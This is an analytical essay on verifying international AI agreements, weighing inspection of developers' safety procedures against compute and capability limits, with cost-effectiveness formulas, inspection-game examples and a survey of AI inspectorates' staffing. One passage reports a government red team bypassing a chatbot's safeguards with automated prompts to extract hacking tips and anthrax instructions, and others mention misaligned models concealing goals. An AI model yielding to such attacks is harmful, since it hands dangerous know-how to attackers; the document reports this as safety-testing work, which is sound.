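# Inspecting AI safety procedures or limiting AI capabilities: where diplomatic and verification effort buys more assurance

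## What inspectors could be asked to check, and the argument about where to spend effort

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether a government, or a company under its jurisdiction, keeps the rules it has accepted for building and using advanced AI. These rules mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments could send inspectors to check the steps a developer takes to make a model safe, the computing power that goes into it, what the finished model can do, or how well the developer guards it against theft. Negotiators' time and qualified inspectors are scarce, so it matters which of these comes first. One argument is that safety steps are a poor choice because nobody has shown that they make a powerful model safe.

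### How developers build a frontier model

Developers train frontier models on AI chips, processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, which they install by the thousand in data centres. The usual unit for that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives figures that show the scale. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would have taken the same sixteen chips almost six years. Developers therefore use far more chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,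 2025) puts frontier development at thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

That computation happens in a training run. Software feeds data to the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until its outputs improve. Pre-training comes first and uses very large datasets, from which the model learns general patterns. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks and ways of behaving. Most safety training happens at this later stage. For instance, a developer might train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Developers don't program this behaviour by hand, and even they can learn little from reading the weights, so they run evaluations to test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Some also hold a risk review on the results. After this, the developer releases the model to customers, though it can use the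 model for its own research before that.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development while keeping chips in use, and sketches how a developer might report what its chips are used for. In its example, 64% of computing power goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, while 7% is idle. An inspector visiting a data centre would find all this work running on much the same machines.

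### Verification, and what a party leaves out of its declaration

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Researchers borrow two terms from computer security, calling the party that tries to show it complies the Prover and the party that judges this the Verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would be both. Some methods need no cooperation from the Prover. Satellites, for example, can detect a large data centre and its power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are computing, so most proposals depend on access that the Prover grants.

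Inspectors also need a verification target, meaning a specific fact to establish. "The company develops AI responsibly" is too vague to be one, but "this model went through these two tests before release" is specific enough. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat translating governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects verifiability to largely determine which rules reach the negotiating table.

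Most schemes start from a declaration. The Prover reports its data centres and what it does with them, confidentially if possible, and the Verifier checks the report. Declared activity is everything in that report. Baker and colleagues point out that the report may be false, or it may be true and describe something the agreement forbids. Undeclared activity is training or use of AI on hardware that the Prover has not reported, such as a hidden data centre or a large number of scattered chips. Unreported work on reported chips falls between the two. To catch it, a Verifier needs compute accounting, a record of how all the declared chips were used, which auditors can compare with the chips' capacity.

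The distinction matters because a cheater can choose where to cheat. Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of false declarations but only 10% of hidden data centres. A government determined to break the agreement will build a hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught will be about 10%, however good the check on declarations is. Baker and colleagues conclude more generally that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

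### Four targets

The compute cap in the table below condenses Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues; the other clauses are illustrative. A "covered model" is one large enough for the agreement to apply.

| Target | Example of a treaty clause | What the inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety procedures | Each Party shall ensure that developers give every covered model the agreed safety training and keep records of it. | Whether the developer carried out the step |
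| Compute cap | No Party shall conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. | How much computation each run used, and whether there were other runs |
| Weight security | Each Party shall ensure that the weights of covered models stay encrypted and inside declared facilities. | Whether an intruder or an insider could copy the weights |
| Capability evaluations | Each Party shall have covered models tested, before wide release, for how far they ease access to weapons of mass destruction. | What the model can do |

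Safety procedures are agreed steps in building or testing a model. Besides safety training, they could include a required test, a risk review, or filters on what users may ask.

A compute cap can limit the computation used in a single training run. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for anything above 10²² FLOP. To keep large runs from going undetected, they would also have states move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. A cap can also limit the share of computing power used for a particular purpose. Larsen and Dean propose that a developer use at most 15% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable.

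Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft. Training a model may take months, but anyone who copies the weights can run it without a training run for an inspector to find. Checking weight security takes rather different skills from checking the other three targets. Baker and colleagues leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies outside the main scope of their methods, though they think whistleblower programmes and some chip features could help with it.

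Capability evaluations come closest to measuring what governments presumably care about, since a model is dangerous because of its capabilities. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before a training run, and testing it afterwards is too late for anyone who wanted the model never to exist, so they settle for computation as a proxy.

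### Telling a procedure from a limit

A safety procedure is something a developer has to do, and doing it counts as compliance however powerful the model turns out to be. A capability limit bounds how powerful an AI system may become, either directly or through an input such as computing power. A developer complies by staying under that bound, even if its work is careless.

A mandatory test is hard to classify because it can be either a procedure or part of a limit. If a treaty only requires every developer to test new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks and send the results to an inspectorate, the test is a procedure. A developer could report an alarming score, release the model the next day and still be in full compliance. If the treaty also bars developers from releasing or using any model that scores above a certain level, the rule as a whole becomes a limit, even though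 the test and the inspector's visit stay the same.

One test distinguishes limits from procedures in most clauses. A clause contains a limit if a developer could complete every required step and still have to stop because the model is too capable or used too much computation. A rule that a developer must finish safety training before release is a procedure, even though it delays release, because the developer can release a model of any capability once the training is done.

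Current proposals mix safety procedures with capability limits. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on inputs, "safety gates" (standards that developers must meet before they go further), and speed limits on progress itself. A gate can be a procedure or a limit, depending on what it takes to pass. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) discusses a freeze under which developers could not use models above a chosen capability level for AI research, which is a limit that relies on a capability evaluation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a less clear-cut provision. If monitoring of an approved training run turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, the treaty's technical body may order a pause. This sets a kind of ceiling, but its level is not written down, so a developer learns where it is only when the order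 comes.

Requiring safety procedures may also mean setting limits on capabilities, which someone would then have to verify. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a rule requiring safeguards must come with some restriction for developers who have not met it, such as a halt to all training runs above a certain size.

Weight security does not fit well into the division between safety procedures and capability limits. Keeping weights encrypted is a developer procedure, but its purpose is to control who has the model. It doesn't limit what the model can do or make it behave better.

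### Unvalidated and unverifiable

A rule can fail to protect anyone for two unrelated reasons. It may be unverifiable, meaning outsiders cannot tell whether a party follows it, or unvalidated, meaning nobody has yet shown that following it makes harm less likely or less severe. A rule's validity is how much it would reduce harm if everyone followed it, whether or not anyone could check.

If a rule required a safety committee to meet before each training run, inspectors could probably verify compliance by reading the minutes and interviewing the members, but the meetings might still achieve nothing. A rule that no model may conceal goals of its own would be very valuable if developers kept it. But in *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for verifying them reliably to another party. The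 same brief lists compliance with safety testing and mitigation protocols among the things that parties could verify today or in the near future, though this leaves open how much the protocols help.

Baker and colleagues write that even if a Verifier can robustly confirm that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark on a risk test, it takes a separate analysis to know whether the rule addresses the original worry. Both examples are limits, which can be unvalidated just as safety procedures can. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

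"Unvalidated" is also weaker than "useless". A procedure that nobody has shown to work may work.

### The argument in four premises

The case against spending effort on procedures is about opportunity cost, meaning what governments give up elsewhere by pursuing them. It turns on assurance, the fall in expected harm that a party can justifiably credit to a verified rule. The premises are these:

1. Diplomatic and inspection capacity is scarce, and governments can move it from one target to another.
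2. Verified compliance with unvalidated procedures yields little assurance.
3. Limits yield more assurance for the same effort.
4. Pursuing procedures displaces limits.

If all four hold, governments should put their effort into limits, but the argument depends on all four. Low assurance from procedures would be no reason to avoid them if they took almost no effort, or if governments could pursue limits just as vigorously at the same time. Moving inspectors to limits would not help either if limits provided no more assurance. Any comparison therefore has to weigh the assurance a rule provides against the effort of negotiating and checking it. Work on procedures can also take more than inspectors' time away from limits. A government has limited political capital, meaning the attention, goodwill and domestic support it can use to reach an agreement, and one that has just announced a deal on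 procedures may feel that it has dealt with AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord of September 2026 between President Trump and six AI companies covered internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each premise is disputed. Even if capacity is scarce, using it on one target may not leave less for another. According to Baker and colleagues, much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because the Verifier must first identify which models, data and code a developer used.

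Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their argument is more about whether procedures can be checked than whether they are valid. Baker and colleagues add that checked procedures could still be worth having because a country may take more care if it can see that its rivals are not cutting corners.

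Critics also question the supposed advantage of limits. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that under one ambitious plan for compute limits, the parties would still have to trust declarations, inspectors, classification rules and monitoring hardware, and that many of the systems the plan needs do not yet exist. Cankaya, who works on verifying compute, doubts that checking only aggregates such as a model's total training FLOP would be enough.

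On displacement, Baker (2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson from history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, arguing that states should build an initial, incomplete verification system, with authorities and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Scher and colleagues want a strict cap and say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, yet they also propose to reach their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

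## How to compare assurance per unit of effort

Two of the four premises are comparisons: verified procedures yield little assurance, and limits yield more for the same effort. Testing them takes one measure that fits both kinds of rule. A simple candidate divides the harm that inspection prevents by what inspection costs:

return = v × Δp / c

Here v is the rule's validity, the share of expected harm that would disappear if everyone followed the rule. Δp is how much inspection raises the chance that they follow it. The cost c covers inspectors' time, the secrets the inspected party gives up (the disclosure cost) and political capital. The product v × Δp is the assurance inspection provides.

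The formula leaves out the reassurance a government gets from seeing its rivals comply, which has some value even if they would have complied anyway and Δp is zero.

Published rankings tend to be less explicit than a numerical formula. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research and ranks them by informally weighing drawbacks, such as privacy loss and development work, against benefits, such as effectiveness against likely cheaters. The numbers in a formula are also guesses, but readers can see them.

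### Estimating the three terms

An unvalidated procedure still has a validity above zero. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in five chance that a type of safety training removes half of the expected harm, and that otherwise it does nothing. Then v is 0.1. But there is little evidence to support the "one in five". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes great uncertainty about which safeguards would prevent misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It adds that many experts expect the research to take years or decades. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might approve AI development based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It resorts to limits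 on training compute because the field understands AI safety too poorly to base an agreement on anything better.

That makes limits easier to write down, but it doesn't show how much harm they prevent. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a cap can also become less valid over time. With more efficient algorithms, a developer can stay under the threshold and still build the model it was supposed to prevent. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer before answering.

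Estimating Δp means comparing two worlds, only one of which anyone observes. If most developers would carry out safety training for commercial reasons, flawless inspection of that training changes little. Detection is also different from compliance. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a condition from Avenhaus and Canty's 1996 textbook on inspection: a rational party cheats only if

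P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

A party that values the gain from cheating as much as it fears the penalty will comply once its chance of getting caught reaches 50%. For a party that values the gain nine times as much as it fears the penalty, the chance has to reach 90%. Raising detection from 30% to 60% would deter the first party but not the second. Governments that expect a lasting advantage from a secret frontier model presumably resemble the second, but their estimates of that advantage are private.

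Inspectors' time is the easiest part of the effort to estimate, but it depends heavily on the rule being verified. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which chips store traces of their work and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. With ten million chips in the world, catching a run the size of GPT-3's (OpenAI's 2020 language model, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP) with 90% probability would take about 2.4 million chip inspections a year. Catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6,000, because a larger run occupies more chips and a random sample is more likely to include one. At Shavit's working rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, the smaller run would require 2,400 inspectors and the larger run six. A lower compute cap therefore takes far more inspection, though it probably also prevents more harm.

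Technical studies often leave out non-technical problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification mechanisms, assesses only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Parshall, who proposes finding hidden chips through their electricity use, likewise sets aside the privacy of meter data.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for a case in which inspectors can confirm a procedure fairly easily, while a compute cap is harder and more expensive to check but would prevent more harm if parties kept to it.

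| | Safety procedures | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (v) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in compliance (Δp) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cost (c), in arbitrary units | 30 | 60 |
| Assurance (v × Δp) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Return (v × Δp / c) | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |

The cap returns a quarter more assurance per unit of effort. If the procedures' validity were 0.125 instead of 0.1, the two returns would be equal, and at 0.13 the procedures would return more. Nobody has measured the validity of a safety procedure, let alone to within a few hundredths. The cap's 0.5 is just as uncertain, and at 0.4 the returns would also be equal.

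The comparison requires only the ratio of the two validities. On these figures, a unit of effort produces four times as much compliance when it goes to procedures as when it goes to the cap (0.6/30 against 0.3/60). Procedures therefore provide more assurance per unit of effort if they are more than a quarter as valid as the cap. An official may find it easier to judge whether they meet that threshold than to estimate v, but would still need evidence about both rules.

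It may also be worth researching whether the safety training works before assigning inspectors. The official in our example gives the training a one-in-five chance of removing half the harm. If research could settle the question, the government would choose procedures if the training works, for a return of 0.010, and the cap if it doesn't, for 0.0025. Weighted by their chances, these returns average 0.0040, which is 60% more than the best choice made without the research. Low confidence in procedures is therefore partly a reason to test them. Testing them and inspecting data centres would mostly involve different people, so the two efforts need not compete much.

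The assurance gained per unit of effort also changes over time. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements regulating computation in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. A government that considered only today's Δp would rank compute limits too low and might never build the equipment that would raise Δp.

### The next visit and the average visit

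With random inspection, the hundredth visit adds much less assurance than the first. A single figure for each target's assurance per unit of effort leaves out this decline, so it can't justify putting all the effort into the target with the highest figure.

Suppose a country has declared 100 sites, five of them are in breach, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that the first guilty site escapes is 80/100. Given that, the chance for the next is 79/99, and so on for all five:

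80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The inspectors therefore find at least one breach with a chance of about 68%, provided that they recognise a breach when they see it. More visits help less and less:

| Visits | Chance of finding at least one breach | Percentage points added by the last 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 68 |
| 40 | 93% | 25 |
| 60 | 99% | 6 |
| 80 | almost 100% | 1 |

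The first 40 visits add an average of 2.3 percentage points each, but the next 20 add only about 0.3 points each. An inspectorate deciding where to send people next should compare that marginal return, rather than the average, with what the same visits would achieve elsewhere. It should keep moving people until the next visit prevents about as much harm at every target. Some effort may therefore belong with procedures once the most productive inspections of limits are done, even if limits have the higher average return.

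This advice fails when early effort achieves little and later effort achieves a lot. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) modelled an inspector dividing fixed resources between two parties. The inspector should spread the effort over both if each extra unit raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, but should concentrate on one, chosen at random so that neither can relax, if each extra unit raises it by more. They also found that fixing the split in advance can waste a good deal of effort.

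Their model concerns two inspected parties, but similar reasoning applies to targets. Visits to a list of known sites have diminishing returns, whereas negotiating a compute cap probably has increasing returns at first, because the parties have to agree on definitions, register chips and perhaps install monitoring hardware before inspections are useful. Doing only half of that work may provide no assurance. So a government could be right to concentrate its diplomats on one agreement and then spread its inspectors over several targets.

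### An adversary who moves

The 100-site example assumes that breaches occur at random sites, but a cheating government would choose where to put them. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may want to break a rule and conceal it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as an inspection scheme that ideally induces the inspected party to behave legally. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes such games from quality control in a factory, where nobody acts strategically against the inspector.

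The simplest way for a violator to evade inspection is to leave a site off the list. In the example, inspectors who visit only declared sites have no chance of finding an undeclared one, whether they make 20 visits or 100. Dresher (1962) noted in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that a violator may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample.

Suppose a government can break a cap either at a declared site or at a hidden one. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a breach at a declared site if they put all their effort there, and a 50% chance of catching one at a hidden site if they put all their effort into searching. (These figures are again invented, and detection is assumed to rise in proportion to effort.) An inspectorate that considers only detection per unit of effort would send everyone to the declared sites, and the government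 could then cheat at a hidden site with no risk of being caught. With an even split, the risk would be 45% at a declared site and 25% at a hidden one, so the government would still choose the hidden site. The inspectorate does best by putting about 36% of its effort into declared sites and 64% into the search, which makes the risk about 32% at either kind of site.

So the less productive kind of inspection gets more of the effort. The inspectorate does not need to keep this split secret, because knowing it gives a cheater no better option. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it.

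Parshall's study estimates how many inspections it would take to search beyond the declared sites. A cheater in the United States could split a training run over many clusters of 16 H100 chips, each behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP finished within two years would need about 130 such clusters, and about 235,000 sites could host one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one cluster with 95% probability. If the cheater used much larger hosts, where a small cluster is harder to notice, about 6,700 inspections a year would be needed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 40,000, more than the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety regulator OSHA carries out each year.

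Those figures are probably too low. They assume that inspectors find the chips every time they visit a site that is hiding them, and that electricity data have already exposed every cluster at a smaller host. When Parshall tested a crude version of that screening on real meter data, its misses roughly doubled the number of inspections needed. The figures still show clearly diminishing returns. For the 10²⁶ FLOP run with large hosts allowed, 5,350 inspections a year give a 90% chance of discovery. Reaching 95% takes another 1,400, and reaching 99% takes 3,000 beyond that.

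### When one failure cancels the rest

Adding up returns works only if the targets contribute separately. Some are complements, meaning that one protects anybody only if the other holds as well. In that case the return on the first target becomes

return = v × Δp₁ × p₂ / c₁

where p₂ is the chance that the second target holds. Suppose the safety procedures in the worked example do any good only if nobody steals the model's weights, because a thief can run the model without the safeguards, and suppose the chance that the weights stay secure is 0.5. The return on procedures drops from 0.0020 to 0.0010. To match the cap they would now need a validity of 0.25 instead of 0.125. (The cap's own return might depend on weight security too, which would move the break-even point back.)

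When two parts of a regime are complements, the next unit of effort should usually go to the neglected one. If a cap has a 0.9 chance of holding at declared sites and an independent 0.2 chance of holding at hidden sites, it has a 0.18 chance of holding everywhere. Raising the 0.9 to 1.0 increases that to 0.20, while raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases it to 0.27. Improving the stronger part achieves nothing against a cheater who picks the easier route, which is Baker and colleagues' point about the weakest part of a regime.

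Other measures are substitutes that partly duplicate each other. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining imperfect detection methods so that one covers the gaps in another. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of detecting the same violation, together they have a 75% chance, so the second method adds only 25 percentage points. Whether two targets are complements or substitutes can affect the ranking more than modest errors in v.

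### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard the budget for monitoring as typically negligible next to the costs of arming and conflict. In their account, the main obstacle is what inspectors learn. They model a state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, or the first state will cheat. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by arming more effectively, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the first state can safely allow, no deal is possible, however many inspectors are available. Without this trade-off between transparency and security, their model always allows a deal.

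They test the idea on several historical cases. In Iraq before 2003, inspectors who wanted to rule out weapons programmes needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, so access that might have reassured Washington would have endangered him, and he obstructed it even though he no longer had the weapons. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections.

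How much an inspection discloses also depends on how negotiators design it. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The final arrangement allowed access to one production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Inspectors could miss more this way, but both sides found it good enough.

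This means that a government may accept a higher c in return for more assurance up to some point, but refuse to go beyond that point however much assurance it would gain. The worked example leaves out this limit by setting c at 60 for the cap, as though a government could always accept that. How close a target is to the limit depends on which secrets inspectors could learn while checking it. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors can account for AI chips less intrusively than for electricity, which has many other uses, or for algorithms, which take up little space. Records of safety training are likely to be closely tied to a developer's data and methods, so checking a procedure may take little of inspectors' time but expose many secrets.

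Chips pose a separate difficulty because they have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how such technology affects arms control, and Daley borrows their comparison between a missile silo, which is easy to recognise, and a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are large and visible, but the same machines may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. An inspector who checks whether a country is complying with a compute threshold could also learn how fast it can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

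Daley argues that better monitoring may not help with this, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records that a rival stores now and analyses later with better AI. An inspected government that expects this will hand over less. The other side is then less certain and asks for more access, which increases the inspected government's fear of spying. In the worked example, if a new monitoring system raised the cap's Δp from 0.3 to 0.4 but this fear raised the effort it requires from 60 to 90, the return would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0022.

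It is uncertain how often this happens, and some Cold War evidence points the other way. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible after a similar proposal had failed. But satellites needed no access to the other side's facilities, and Daley's worry applies most to methods that do need access, such as logs from chips. Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing a monitoring system so that it reveals little beyond whether the inspected party is complying, and so that this party can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

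### Whether two governments can share a yardstick

A perfect estimate of detection would still leave open how much detection is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which treats "adequate" verification as a political judgement. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, but neither number came from seismology. Opponents of a deal can also use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard for adequate verification.

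That judgement affects how many inspections a given cap requires. In Parshall's figures for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, a government that insists on a 99% chance of discovery needs about 9,800 inspections a year, 83% more than the roughly 5,350 needed by one that accepts 90%. Governments can't settle which chance to require by measurement. The condition for deterrence offers some guidance, since it ties the required chance to the cheater's gain and penalty, but governments will disagree about those as well.

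Two governments are therefore unlikely to calculate the same return. They may fear different harms, which changes v, and they may trust each other to different degrees, which changes Δp. Each gains assurance by inspecting its rival and loses secrets when its rival inspects it, and those losses differ too. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured cooperative inspection during the Cold War because, as the more open society, it already revealed more than the Soviet Union did, and that the Soviet Union resisted because it had more left to hide.

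Such differences can reverse the ranking. Suppose both governments accept every number in the worked example, except that one runs military work on its commercial chips and so puts the effort required for a compute cap at 100 instead of 60. Its return on the cap is then 0.0015, below the 0.0020 for procedures. Without either government making a mistake, it would prefer to negotiate over procedures while its rival would prefer the cap.

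The governments could still share part of the calculation. Sampling probabilities, error rates and the number of visits needed for a given chance of detection are the same for both governments, and technical teams from both sides could test them together. Each government would then add its own estimates of validity, the harm it expects from disclosure, and its tolerance for risk. These don't have to match for a deal, but each side must do better, by its own figures, with the agreement than without it. The rule that achieves this may not be either government's first choice.

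## How scarce inspectors are, and how nuclear and chemical inspectorates divided their time

Inspectorates employ people with particular skills, and some of those skills are much scarcer than others. The worked example ignored this difference by treating effort as one quantity, so that a unit taken from safety procedures could go to a compute cap. The first premise of the case against procedures also assumes that capacity is scarce and that governments can move it between targets.

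### Who could check AI developers today

CAISSI, a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), has no permanent head and no longer regularly publishes its research. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too little. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

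CAISSI is not an inspectorate either. The page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its parent agency NIST, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. The tasks it lists do not include counting chips or auditing training records.

Britain's AI Security Institute is far larger, with £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). But the institute can't force a developer to let it in. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how the top models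 are trained. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", so the companies may share some information, short of full training records.

The European Union's AI Office has the legal power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists. Independent evaluators such as METR, an American research nonprofit, have only the access that developers choose to give them.

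The table lists the American and British bodies alongside the two large arms-control inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Body | Money per year | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10–15 million | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | £66 million | Tests models before and after release; safety research |
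| OPCW | €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million for verification | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, among other work |
| IAEA, safeguards only | Roughly €150 million | More than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites |

The British institute therefore has nearly as much money as the body that polices chemical weapons worldwide. At least in Britain, lack of money is not the main reason AI inspectors are scarce.

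### Money arrives faster than people

The British institute was nearly three years old and had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times. Employees below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

A hundred people on that top salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's annual funding, which also has to cover computing and research grants. At $2 million each, they would cost $200 million, more than twice the budget. So the institute could pay for more staff at its own rates but can't match the laboratories', and has to rely on people who regard the work as a "tour of duty".

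Rules against conflicts of interest make recruitment harder still. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a possible valuation of $900 billion. Many of the people best able to review a frontier developer's code own shares in such a company, and an inspectorate that rivals are supposed to trust can hardly let them keep those shares. The outside auditors that the White House Accord requires will presumably recruit from the same pool.

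A shortage of staff can weaken a rule without anyone changing its text. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. The government currently lacks the model access, methods and talent for this work, and there is no accepted way to measure some risks, such as loss of control. More money would help with hiring, but developing the methods might take years.

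Verification hardware has a similar delay. Harack and colleagues estimate that technology for checking computation in data centres would take five years of serious effort. Shih and colleagues find that the mechanisms the United States and China might use vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A government that decided tomorrow to put all its effort into compute limits would still have to wait for someone to develop the equipment and for the other side to trust it.

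### Which skills can move between targets

Most of the work of counting chips resembles stocktaking. Inspectors compare serial numbers with shipping records, read electricity meters, fit seals and cameras, and look for unlisted equipment. Governments can recruit the hardware engineers, auditors and logistics staff they need from customs services, accounting firms and the data-centre industry, without competing against multimillion pay offers from AI laboratories. But the work can require many inspectors. Shavit's scheme would need 2,400 to catch a training run the size of GPT-3's.

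Reviewing training code or a safety case requires machine-learning researchers. A reviewer has to notice, for example, that a dataset is too small to have had any effect, or that a developer ran a test in a way that hid the result. Someone who has never trained a large model will probably miss both.

Capability evaluations need many of the same researchers. The British institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, got past the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and extracted hacking tips. In another session, four of its experts used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. Such attacks reveal both what a model can do and whether the developer's safeguards work, so a researcher could spend the same week testing either one. Software like this algorithm can also help a small team do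 more, at least for this kind of testing.

Weight security requires people who break into computer networks or defend them. Some of them can also test models' hacking abilities, but they may know little about safety training.

The first premise therefore holds for some kinds of effort but not others. Inspecting safety procedures competes with capability evaluations for the same researchers. It barely competes with chip counting, because a researcher moved from reviewing safety training to counting chips would be expensive and might not do it well. Diplomats and political capital can move more easily between procedures and capability limits, since the same ministers and negotiating teams would handle either subject.

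In the earlier worked example, procedures took 30 units of effort and provided 0.06 of assurance, while the compute cap provided 0.0025 per unit. Moving all 30 units to the cap would add 0.075, more than the 0.06 lost by abandoning procedures. But if 20 of those units are researchers' time that is no use for counting chips, the cap gains only 0.025 and the switch reduces total assurance. Switching increases assurance only if the cap can absorb more than 24 of the 30 units, or 80%. These figures are invented, but the condition applies generally. Even if limits provide more assurance per unit of effort, that does not justify dropping procedures unless most of the effort can be moved to limits.

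### Nuclear inspectors and declared material

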